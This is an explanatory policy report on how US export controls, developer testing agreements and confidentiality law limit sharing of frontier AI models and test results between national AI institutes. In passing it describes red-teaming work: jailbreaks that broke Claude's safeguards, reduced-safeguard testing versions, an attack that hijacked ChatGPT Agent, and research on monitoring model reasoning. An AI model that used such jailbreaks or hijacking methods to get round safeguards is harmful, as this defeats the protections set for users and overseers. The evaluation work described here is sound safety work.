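# How export controls and developer testing agreements limit the sharing of frontier AI models with foreign and international evaluators

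## What an outside evaluator needs and who controls it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments, companies and non-profit groups test them to learn whether they could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether the developer's safeguards would prevent this. In the United States and the United Kingdom, government testing depends mainly on voluntary agreements between developers and a national institute.

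An institute in another country, or an international body, may want to test the same model or at least read what the first institute found. Passing along the model or the findings is onward sharing. A contract, a confidentiality law, an export control or an informal government request can prevent it. Which of these matters depends a good deal on what the evaluator wants, such as a test score or a copy of the model.

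### What an evaluator can ask for

The least sensitive item is a result the developer has already published, usually in a document released with a new model. Any evaluator in any country can read it and compare it with the developer's safety policy. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. They consider this insufficient because public information rarely gives the exact test conditions, or enough detail to tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding.

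Unpublished results fill part of that gap, and they vary a lot in depth. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify the kinds of access that developers give or could give. The least detailed is a bare assurance, such as when OpenAI once attested to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. In the most detailed, the evaluator reads full internal reports and transcripts of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The evaluator can then judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test, and whether the developer ran the test only with safeguards switched on. Developers can also disclose the contents of the training data, which helps an evaluator guess what the model may have learned.

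With remote access to a released model, the evaluator can ask its own questions. The model stays on the developer's computers, and the evaluator sends inputs and receives outputs, usually through an API (an interface for other software). This is enough to check the developer's claims about the product that customers use. But it is a poor way to find out what the model could do at its worst, because the public version's safeguards can hide its real ability and query limits may leave the evaluator with too small a sample. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of national institutes, also warns that evaluators who do not work to draw out a model's abilities may miss some that it does not display under default settings. Testing at this stage also comes late, because the public already has the model.

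Access before release lets the evaluator look for dangerous abilities and jailbreaks (ways of getting round the safeguards) while the developer can still delay the launch or fix the fault. Some developers also let evaluators read the model's written reasoning, which helps to distinguish a task the model cannot do from one it declines to do. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. They add that evaluators given three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. Short access periods also make onward sharing difficult, because a second institute that must first wait for permission could easily miss the whole testing period.

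A reduced-safeguard version is a copy of the model with its refusals and filters weakened or removed. Testers want one because they can't tell from a refusal whether a model is able to write attack code. Without the refusals, they can estimate the harm that would follow if somebody later defeated the safeguards. They can also compare this version with the safeguarded one to see how much protection the safeguards add. However, Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use such a version for help with a cyberattack.

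The last thing an outside evaluator may need is the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer, who can no longer monitor its use or cut it off. A copy also gives the evaluator white-box access, which lets it read and alter the model's internal activity as it runs, and retrain the model to see what abilities emerge. These methods can uncover dangerous abilities that questioning alone misses.

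Much of this does not require a copy of the weights, though. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can indirectly run any process on the model without copying the weights. Grey-box access is a middle ground in which the developer reveals some internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or lets the evaluator retrain the model on data the evaluator chooses. Withholding the weights lowers the risk but does not remove it. An evaluator who sees enough of those probabilities may be able to work out the model's size and design, and Charnock and colleagues cite research suggesting that deeper access could let someone recover parts of the weights.

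This ordering is only rough. A red-teaming transcript that names pathogens or describes a working way around a filter could do more damage in the wrong hands than a month of ordinary queries to a released model. Developers and regulators also disagree on how far up the scale an evaluator should go. The Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the word. Charnock and colleagues propose reading it as three levels: queries with minimal information as current best practice, grey-box access with substantial information as the state of the art, and white-box access with comprehensive information as a more innovative approach. The Code does not oblige developers to accept this reading.

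In practice, the developer is the first to decide what access an outside evaluator gets. Brundage and colleagues write that when companies give outsiders access to non-public material, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They add that companies can heavily influence the timing and scope of the evaluation and what the evaluator may publish.

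### The institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently give it models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed.

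Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. UK AISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, says it has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to top models, and lists sharing findings with allies among its tasks.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the office, unlike CAISI and UK AISI, has a statutory power to evaluate models and to require access to them. The analysis also describes AI companies as reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. ENISA, the EU's separate cybersecurity agency, has an obvious interest in models that can find and exploit software flaws.

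The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links the national institutes. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: the European Union as a whole, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya. The Network's first guidance document, finished in July 2026, covers methods for automated tests of a model's abilities. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards and most of the particular problems of testing AI agents. Members still have separate interests, and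 NIST (2026) says that CAISI will continue to advocate for US interests in the Network's discussions.

Proposals for an international AI agency often assume that it would draw on a few national institutes instead of building its own testing staff. The institutes already have specialists and working relationships with developers, and CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings. Each additional party with deep access also adds a possible source of leaks and takes up the developer's staff time. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) advised the Network itself to choose work that suits the institutes' strengths and benefits from collaboration. But an agency that relied on the institutes would know frontier systems mostly second-hand. If CAISI tested a version of a model with reduced safeguards and could share only a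 two-line conclusion, the agency could not rerun the test or detect an ability that CAISI had not looked for.

### The vocabulary of US export control

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the American rules on sending commercial goods, software and technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which like CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, issues and enforces them. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they apply to items in the United States and to items of US origin anywhere in the world, with exceptions that include published information and software. American law can therefore affect a decision in London or Brussels about an American model.

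Six terms recur in the discussion of AI models.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States, in any manner | A developer in San Francisco copies a model's weights to a server in London. |
| Reexport | Sending an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another | A British institute forwards those weights to Paris. |
| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | The developer shows a French engineer in its San Francisco office the source code used to train the model. |
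| License | Permission from BIS for an export or reexport that needs one | BIS allows the developer to send the weights to one British institute. |
| License exception | A standing permission to export without applying, under stated conditions | An exception that covered weights sent to allied governments would let the developer send them without applying, if it kept to the conditions. |
| Is-informed letter | A letter by which BIS tells one company that it needs a license for named exports | BIS writes to one developer that its newest model now needs a license, and its competitors receive no letter. |

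Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a license depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what, according to a BIS guide hosted by the shipping insurer Steamship Mutual. A change in any of these factors can change whether a license is needed, so permission to send a model to one institute does not mean that another may receive it.

The law treats a deemed export as an export to the country of the recipient's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule exempts US citizens, US permanent residents and people with certain protected status. A matching rule for deemed reexports can apply abroad, such as when a British institute shows American technology to a colleague from a third country. Both rules cover technology and source code (the program as programmers wrote it), but not object code (the form that a computer runs).

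None of these definitions mentions sending prompts to a model that stays on an American server, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models.

Is-informed letters make the rules harder to predict. BIS can use one to require a license for items that did not need one before. It sometimes sends these letters before issuing a public rule, and *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (Export Compliance Daily, 2023) reports that it did so with chip companies in 2022. A foreign institute could read all the published regulations and still not know that its supplier had received such a letter.

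### Three permissions

If an American developer has given UK AISI remote access to a reduced-safeguard version of an unreleased model and the French institute also wants to test it, up to three parties have to agree.

Up to three parties control whether the British institute can share its access or findings. The first is the developer, which runs the computers and has probably limited by contract who may use the access and who may see the results. The second is the British government, which is responsible for what its institute discloses and may consider the findings sensitive for its own security. The third is the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), if the transfer counts as an export or reexport and needs a license.

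Sharing a published score requires none of the three permissions. Sharing an unpublished finding normally requires permission from the developer and the first institute's government, and may also require it from BIS if the finding contains controlled technology. Sharing a copy of the weights may require all three. If the first institute is CAISI, two of the three permissions come from the US government, and both CAISI and BIS are part of the Commerce Department.

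Getting one permission does not remove the need for others. Under the EAR, complying with either American export law or foreign law does not excuse a company from complying with the other. A BIS license would not release UK AISI from a confidentiality promise to the developer or oblige the developer to give the French institute any access.

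## What the testing agreements grant

A developer that lets a government institute test an unreleased model often records the arrangement in a memorandum of understanding (MOU), which sets out what each side intends to do. The British government has published several of its memoranda in full. The American ones do not appear to be public, so the best evidence is announcements from NIST and the companies.

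### The American agreements

The US institute signed its first memoranda in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after public release. NIST did not define "major", so outsiders cannot tell whether a modest update to an existing model would count. The institute and the companies also planned joint research on measuring models' abilities and risks and on reducing those risks.

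NIST said the American institute would work closely with UK AISI when giving the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, according to the late 2024 entries in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*.

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST says that these build on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". NIST did not specify in its announcement which terms had changed.

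NIST now describes the testing more fully than the 2024 announcement did. CAISI can test models before release, and those tests may use versions with reduced safeguards or take place in classified settings. It can also assess models after release and do other research. Evaluators from other parts of the US government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes to work on AI and national security. NIST says the parties drafted the agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI.

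The American agreements already allow some sharing beyond CAISI, but the sharing NIST describes stays inside the US government. NIST does not say whether the developer must approve each evaluator from another agency, or whether those evaluators get the same access as CAISI staff.

The 2026 announcement also mentions no foreign institute, whereas the 2024 one named the British institute as a partner. This is weak evidence that the terms changed, since a press release can easily leave out a clause. However, NIST now says that one purpose of the agreements is to give government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". A government that tests models partly to see how it compares with other countries has a reason to keep some findings to itself.

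Microsoft describes its own agreement in a little more detail in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. The company says that it and NIST will improve methods of adversarial assessment, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse a system, and that they plan to develop shared datasets and procedures. Microsoft also intends to pursue research and evaluation with AI institutes in other countries, and to work on testing methods through the International Network. This is more open to foreign institutes than anything in NIST's announcement, but Microsoft does not promise them access to unreleased models.

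### Clauses in NIST's standard forms

NIST has a standard form for joint research with a company, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* reports that CAISI has used one at least once, with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for secure computation between organisations. It is not public whether CAISI's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and the other developers follow this form.

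The frontier agreements may depart from NIST's standard template. The template, in NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), allows only NIST employees on NIST's project team, while CAISI's tests are open to evaluators from across government. The parties to a CRADA can also write exceptions into an appendix. The template therefore shows what NIST ordinarily offers a company, but the frontier agreements cannot be assumed to contain the same clauses.

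A second form comes from ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a NIST programme that tests AI dialogue systems on everyday tasks such as planning meals. These tests have much lower stakes than tests for cyberattack skills, but NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement* is useful because it deals with remote access.

| Subject | CRADA template | ARIA agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the developer's material to others | NIST needs the company's written consent, unless the law requires disclosure. | NIST may not redistribute the connecting software or login credentials, except as the agreement allows. |
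| Publishing results | Each side gives the other 30 days to check for confidential or patentable information. | NIST may publish the system's anonymised responses and the results as it sees fit. |
| Leaving early | Either side may leave on 30 days' written notice. | Either side may leave on 30 days' notice. |
| After the work ends | NIST returns or destroys the company's material, and its duty of confidentiality continues. | NIST deletes the software and credentials within 60 days but may keep one copy as proof of compliance. |

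Both forms treat the developer's material differently from the results of a test. Under the CRADA template, NIST may not make a company's confidential information available "to any other person, firm, corporation, partnership, association or other entity" without consent. This restriction covers foreign institutes, so NIST would need the company's consent to send confidential documents about an unreleased model to an institute in Paris or Tokyo.

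NIST would have more freedom with a score it had produced itself. The template's definition of confidential information covers what the company supplies, including data the company creates alone at its own facilities. It does not automatically cover data that NIST generates, which NIST may use for its own purposes as long as it respects its other obligations. The 30-day review lets the company check a publication for confidential information, but gives it no general veto over unflattering results. The review clause applies to publications and other public disclosures, so it is unclear whether NIST would have to offer this review before sending a result privately to a foreign institute.

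Neither form has a clause on sharing with foreign evaluators. The CRADA template does require the company to comply with US export law, including the EAR, and it allows NIST to end the agreement immediately if a foreign company or government gains control of the company.

### The British memoranda

The published British memoranda, all signed by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), are broad statements of cooperation. They mostly cover matters such as AI in public services, data centres and scientific research, and testing takes up a paragraph or less in each.

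The earliest agreement, from February 2025, is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Under it, Anthropic and UK AISI continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. It does not mention access to models before release. The July agreement, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), is more tentative. It lists things the cooperation "may include", including a new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI and work to spread knowledge of model capabilities across government.

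Google DeepMind's commitment, made in December 2025, is the clearest. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) includes "priority technical access to its frontier models" for UK AISI. This phrase leaves most practical questions open, including how long before release the access begins, whether UK AISI can have a reduced-safeguard version, and who UK AISI has priority over. If CAISI also has priority, the two institutes may get access at the same time, or one may have to wait for the other.

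All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, and none has a clause on foreign evaluators or on passing access or results to a third party. The lack of such a clause is not permission to share, because each memorandum leaves any binding agreements between the parties unaffected. UK AISI may well have separate contracts with these companies that contain strict confidentiality terms, and a reader could not tell from the memoranda.

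UK AISI has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, separate from the one that DSIT signed. Its text does not appear to be public, but *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, by two Google DeepMind employees (Isaac and Larter, 2025), describes what it covers. The company had worked with the institute on tests of its most capable models since November 2023, and the new memorandum extends this work to more basic research. Google DeepMind will share proprietary models, data and ideas with the institute, and the two will publish joint reports. The research topics include how to monitor a model's written reasoning and how AI might affect the labour market. Other institutes will be able to read the joint reports, but a paper on monitoring methods is no substitute for an evaluation of a particular unreleased model.

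UK AISI and CAISI each announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day in May 2026. UK AISI's announcement, *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, is only a few sentences long and gives no terms. UK AISI's work with Microsoft covers methods for evaluating high-risk abilities, tests of safeguards, and research on how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations.

### Agreements in other countries

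Developers have also started to make agreements with other governments. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has signed a memorandum with Microsoft. According to TechNode Global, the two will research AI agents, develop tests and exchange findings on safety and security. They may share this information with "relevant ecosystem partners where appropriate", which is unusually open wording for such an agreement. TechNode Global does not say who the partners are or who decides what is appropriate.

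The same memorandum leaves access to frontier models unresolved. IMDA, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Microsoft will explore a framework for how governments and infrastructure operators could responsibly get access for purposes such as safety testing. They plan a joint white paper on what those users need and what model providers would have to consider. This gives Singapore a role in designing the rules for access, but the report does not indicate that Microsoft has agreed to hand over a particular model for testing.

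In May 2026, Australia signed a memorandum with the United Kingdom to support the Australian AI Safety Institute, which it was still setting up. The Australian Government (2026) lists three aims: to share information and expertise, conduct joint research and support the International Network. These aims do not include access to developers' models. The Australian institute could learn a good deal from UK AISI about building tests and still have no unreleased frontier models to run them on.

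### Why access stops with the first institute

Governments have sometimes been more ambitious. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to "share model access", according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* promised that they would work together "seamlessly". But the agreement was between the two governments, and no developer signed it. The American institute did not announce its first two agreements with developers until four months later.

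Parties that promise to share access with each other can share only the access they are free to share. An agreement normally creates rights and duties only for the parties who make it. If Anthropic agrees to let CAISI test a model, CAISI may use the model on the agreed terms, and Anthropic has promised nothing to anyone else. A court can sometimes let an outsider enforce a contract written for the outsider's benefit, but a French institute would need to find such a promise in the text. The British memoranda are not contracts, so an outsider could not enforce them this way.

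CAISI may not be able to solve this by transferring its own rights. Under the CRADA template, neither side may assign the agreement or any rights under it without the other's written consent, except to a company that takes over the developer's business. If CAISI's agreements have a similar clause, it would need the developer's written consent to let the French institute take its place for a week of testing, even if both governments wanted this.

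The developer can always agree to let another institute take part. The joint tests of 2024 went ahead because Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the models. A developer could also consent in advance by naming the institutes that may join a test or receive its results. Because testing periods are so short, advance consent would be more useful to the second institute than a case-by-case request. But the developer would be accepting a new evaluator before knowing how dangerous the model was, and a cautious company may refuse for that reason.

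### How a voluntary agreement can shrink

The first institute's own access is not secure either. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls the work with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing voluntary collaborations". A developer can reduce access without formally withdrawing, by delivering the next model days before release instead of weeks, or by supplying only the version with full safeguards. Wording such as "may include" or "priority" is loose enough that the company could still claim to have kept to the memorandum.

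Both of NIST's standard forms let either side formally withdraw in 30 days, which could be less time than it takes to plan and run a careful evaluation. After a withdrawal under the ARIA agreement, NIST keeps the data from earlier tests but must stop using the developer's system. An institute in this position could still analyse old results but could not check whether a later version had become more dangerous.

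Governments can change the terms too. CAISI renegotiated its partnerships to follow new political instructions. In 2026 the US government asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI, and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 as a result. Because its memorandum is non-binding, UK AISI has little recourse when a developer's home government makes such a request.

Developers have reasons to stay in these agreements. Microsoft says that only institutes such as CAISI and UK AISI, and the agencies they work with, have the expertise needed to test for national security risks. A company that left would lose this help and would probably have to explain its decision in public. These incentives seem strong enough to keep the main partnerships going in some form. They are less likely to protect the details that matter most to an evaluator, such as two extra weeks or a version of the model without refusals,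 because outsiders would rarely notice if those disappeared.

In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sent in August, a group of U.S. senators argued that a rigorous and predictable process for evaluating frontier models "requires a statutory framework". They asked the administration to explain, within 30 days, its current policy on limiting access. A statute could make testing in the United States less dependent on goodwill, but foreign institutes would have a right to take part only if Congress granted it.

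### Project Glasswing

Developers can also give selected outsiders access to a model without a testing agreement. Anthropic uses Project Glasswing to give organisations it selects access to a model with strong cyber abilities, so that they can find and fix weaknesses in software. The programme is a more obvious fit for organisations that maintain important software or defend networks than for a government institute that wants to measure the model's dangers.

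ENISA's entry to the programme shows that public bodies outside the United States can join. But admission only lets an organisation use the model on Anthropic's terms. A security team can do valuable work with a model that refuses some requests, but an evaluator may need a version with reduced safeguards, enough queries and the freedom to report what it finds. A place in the programme does not by itself guarantee any of these. It also does not entitle a participant to bring in a colleague from another country's institute, because Anthropic would have to decide on that person's access separately.

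## Passing on test results

An institute that isn't allowed to share its access to a model can sometimes share its test results. The recipient doesn't need an account on the developer's computers, and most reports are much harder to misuse than a copy of the weights. The British and American institutes have exchanged results since 2024, and the best public evidence of how these exchanges work comes from the first year.

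### The tests of 2024

In June 2024 UK AISI tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, UK AISI then shared its results with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, now CAISI) under a memorandum between the two countries. US AISI therefore received findings on an unreleased model before August, when it announced its own agreement to test Anthropic's models.

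Anthropic published none of the British results, so evaluators elsewhere learned only that a test had taken place. The depth of the test is also unclear. Anthropic used what it calls internal techniques to get answers that the model would normally refuse to give, and the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* infers from this that UK AISI had only very shallow access. The inference is weak because it rests on what Anthropic left out. If it is correct, the model's refusals may have lowered the scores that US AISI received.

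Later that year both institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, each for a limited period before release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the tests as "separate but complementary". Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and on how to interpret the findings. They gave each developer their findings before release and afterwards published one technical report on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI (2024)) and another on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI (2024)).

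| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| Joint report | 19 November 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| Subjects | Biology, cyberattack skills, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, cyberattack skills, software and AI development |
| US cyber tests | Solved 32.5% of 40 public tasks | Solved 45% of the same 40 tasks |
| UK cyber tests at "apprentice" level (one to three years' professional experience) | Solved 36% of 14 tasks | Solved 36% or 46% of 13 tasks (the report contains both figures) |
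| UK biology findings | Unpublished | Unpublished |

UK AISI gave no reason in either report for withholding its biology findings, and neither institute disclosed whether US AISI saw them privately. UK AISI also broke through Claude's safeguards with a mixture of public and private jailbreaks. The institutes published this result, which showed that the safeguards were weak, but withheld how the private jailbreaks worked.

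Some American agencies saw more of the testing than the public did. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped US AISI with the cyber tests. They read transcripts of o1's attempts and commented on how realistic the tasks were. Institutes in other countries had to wait for the joint report, which came out 13 days after o1's release. OpenAI did not include the results in the system card, the document it published with the model.

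### Joint reports since 2024

As of late October 2026, UK AISI's website lists no later joint report with the American institute on an unreleased American model. In 2026 UK AISI presented its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as its own work.

The institutes continued to work together. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) described CAISI's research on the two companies' systems as "completed in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute". OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reads more like an account of two separate projects. CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. UK AISI tried to break OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. For this work, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, model versions without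 certain guardrails, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI does not mention either institute receiving the other's findings.

In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint report on the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model developed by Moonshot AI. They assessed it a week after its release and shortly before its weights were due to be published. CAISI had evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, under its own name. The institutes did not need an American company's permission to discuss Kimi K3 with each other, so the report is weak evidence that they still share findings on unreleased American models.

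NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes some results for American models, which the two institutes tested with system-level safeguards switched off. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, and Kimi K3 reached step 17. From an average like this, other governments can tell roughly how far ahead the American models are, but not how any one of them performed. The two institutes may exchange much more in private.

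### What a second evaluator can check

The o1 report shows how much an outside evaluator can do with another institute's results. US AISI gave the model ten attempts at each of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, a public set, and counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. By this measure, o1 solved 18 challenges (45%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%).

Suppose that the French institute had received only those two percentages. It could not have told how much weight to put on the difference. With the full report, it could work out the standard error, which estimates how far a score might move if the evaluators had drawn a different set of tasks. For a share p of N tasks solved, the institutes' method comes to:

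√(p(1 − p) / (N − 1)) = √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39) ≈ 0.08

This is 8 percentage points, matching the published figure. The French institute could conclude that o1's ten-point lead was not much larger than the uncertainty in its score.

It could also have rerun the tests. US AISI published a success rate for every challenge, and on one cryptography challenge, "Permuted", o1 succeeded in all ten attempts while no comparison model succeeded once. If the released o1 had kept failing this challenge in Paris, the French evaluators would have known that the two set-ups differed. The model might have been different, since the institutes had tested an early version that lacked some of the final safeguards and had trouble using software tools. The test might also have been different, because US AISI had altered the benchmark's code and fixed errors in some challenges. Small differences like these can change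 scores substantially. NIST reports that in one joint exercise of the International Network, Singapore's institute first recorded a score of 89.9% on a maths benchmark and revised it to 96.2% after debugging.

The British results are much harder to check. Of UK AISI's 47 cyber tasks, 32 were private. Private tasks are useful because they can reflect particular kinds of misuse and a model is less likely to have seen them in training. But outsiders could not rerun them or judge whether UK AISI had rated their difficulty correctly.

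An outsider can see that the numbers conflict. In the report's opening summary, o1 solves 46% of the 13 apprentice-level tasks, the same as the best comparison model. A later section and NIST's web summary both give 36%, which is clearly worse than that model. Six successes out of 13 would be 46%, five would be 38% and four would be 31%, so no whole number of tasks gives 36%. The later section also gives 36% as o1's score for finding vulnerabilities at this level, so someone may have copied that figure into the wrong place. Only someone with UK AISI's records could settle which figure is right.

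Even correct figures would not have shown the limit of o1's abilities. UK AISI wrote that it did not have enough time to assess that limit.

According to the AI Security Institute, Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible combined with "selective disclosure". Evaluators would explain their aims and methods but withhold weapons-related and cyber datasets and the details of jailbreaks. This seems sensible for publication, but it is a drawback when institutes share results with each other, because the most alarming findings are often the ones that a second evaluator most needs to check.

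### Confidentiality law

An American official who wants to send a foreign institute more than a published summary has to consider the Trade Secrets Act. It forbids federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets, or information about its processes, operations or "style of work", that they learned through their jobs, "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law". An employee who breaks this criminal law loses the job and faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both.

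The Act has no exception for allied governments. It does not mention the company's consent, but written consent would probably remove most of the risk, since the company could hardly object to a disclosure it had approved. A statute or a properly made regulation could also authorise the disclosure. The US Food and Drug Administration has a regulation that lets it share companies' confidential information with its foreign counterparts if they promise to protect it and either the company agrees or the agency finds certain other grounds, such as public health. CAISI does not appear to have an equivalent.

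The Trade Secrets Act applies only to American officials, so it did not restrict UK AISI when the institute sent its Claude results to Washington in 2024. But it would have applied to a US AISI employee who wanted to forward any confidential parts to Ottawa.

If CAISI's agreements with developers are CRADAs, a second American law, the CRADA statute, forbids the agency to disclose trade secrets and confidential business information that it obtains from the developer. This duty has no end date. The statute has no express exception for disclosure with consent, although NIST's CRADA template includes one.

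The same statute gives the government more discretion over its own findings. If a result would have been confidential had it come from the company, the laboratory's director may protect it from disclosure for up to five years, but does not have to. CAISI could therefore agree or refuse to keep an unflattering score private at the developer's request.

Freedom-of-information law governs requests from the public, but it also affects exchanges between governments. A developer is unlikely to let UK AISI send a confidential report abroad if a competitor could then get it through a request to the recipient.

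In the United States, Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person". The Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that information is confidential at least when the company normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A developer's internal test report would easily meet this standard. A score that CAISI calculated itself might not, unless it revealed something the developer had supplied. If the company consents to publication, the exemption has little left to protect. Without consent, the Trade Secrets Act generally bars the agency from releasing exempt material voluntarily.

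The British Freedom of Information Act has two relevant exemptions. Section 41 covers information that an authority received from someone else, if publishing it would be a breach of confidence for which that person could sue. If the developer consents to publication, there is no breach and the exemption does not apply. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose publication would be likely to harm a person's commercial interests, which can include results that UK AISI produced itself. The authority must also weigh the public interest before relying on Section 43. The developer's consent makes commercial harm harder to argue but does not by itself rule out this exemption.

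Neither exemption forbids UK AISI from sending a finding to the French institute. Any restriction is more likely to come from a contract with the developer or from the general duty of confidence in English law, which can arise without a contract when someone receives plainly confidential information. The developer's consent lifts this duty only for the disclosures it covers, so permission to inform CAISI would not extend to the French institute or to the AI Office, which has its own confidentiality rules under Article 78 of the EU AI Act.

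### When a finding is controlled technology

Even with the developer's consent, passing on a finding may require an export license. The EAR define technology as information necessary for activities such as developing, producing or using an item. A score almost never fits this definition, but a detailed transcript may if it would help the reader make something on the control list.

For cyber findings, the main entry is 4E001, which includes technology for developing "intrusion software", roughly meaning software designed to evade or defeat a device's protections and then take data from it or make it run outside commands. A related entry, 4D004, covers tools that generate, control or deliver such software. Neither entry covers the intrusion software itself, so working exploit code may not need a license under either. An explanation of how to build the exploit is more likely to be controlled,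 and test transcripts often contain both.

BIS excludes "vulnerability disclosure" from the controls on this technology. The exclusion covers reporting a vulnerability to the people or organisations responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, and analysing it with them, but only when the purpose is to get it fixed.

CAISI's 2025 work on ChatGPT Agent illustrates the limits of this exclusion. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using. CAISI reported it to OpenAI, which fixed the flaws within one business day and later published an outline. If OpenAI had been a foreign company, the exclusion would have covered CAISI's report. It would not cover sending the same attack to the French institute for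 testing on other models, because the institute would not be responsible for the fix. It might cover sending the attack to France's cybersecurity agency if that agency were coordinating a fix.

A transfer outside the exclusion may not need a license, because BIS's license exception for Authorized Cybersecurity Exports covers many of these items and most countries. Exporters cannot use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient will use the item to attack systems without their owners' permission. The EAR are therefore probably a smaller obstacle than the developer's contract when a cyber finding is sent to an allied institute in London, Paris or Tokyo.

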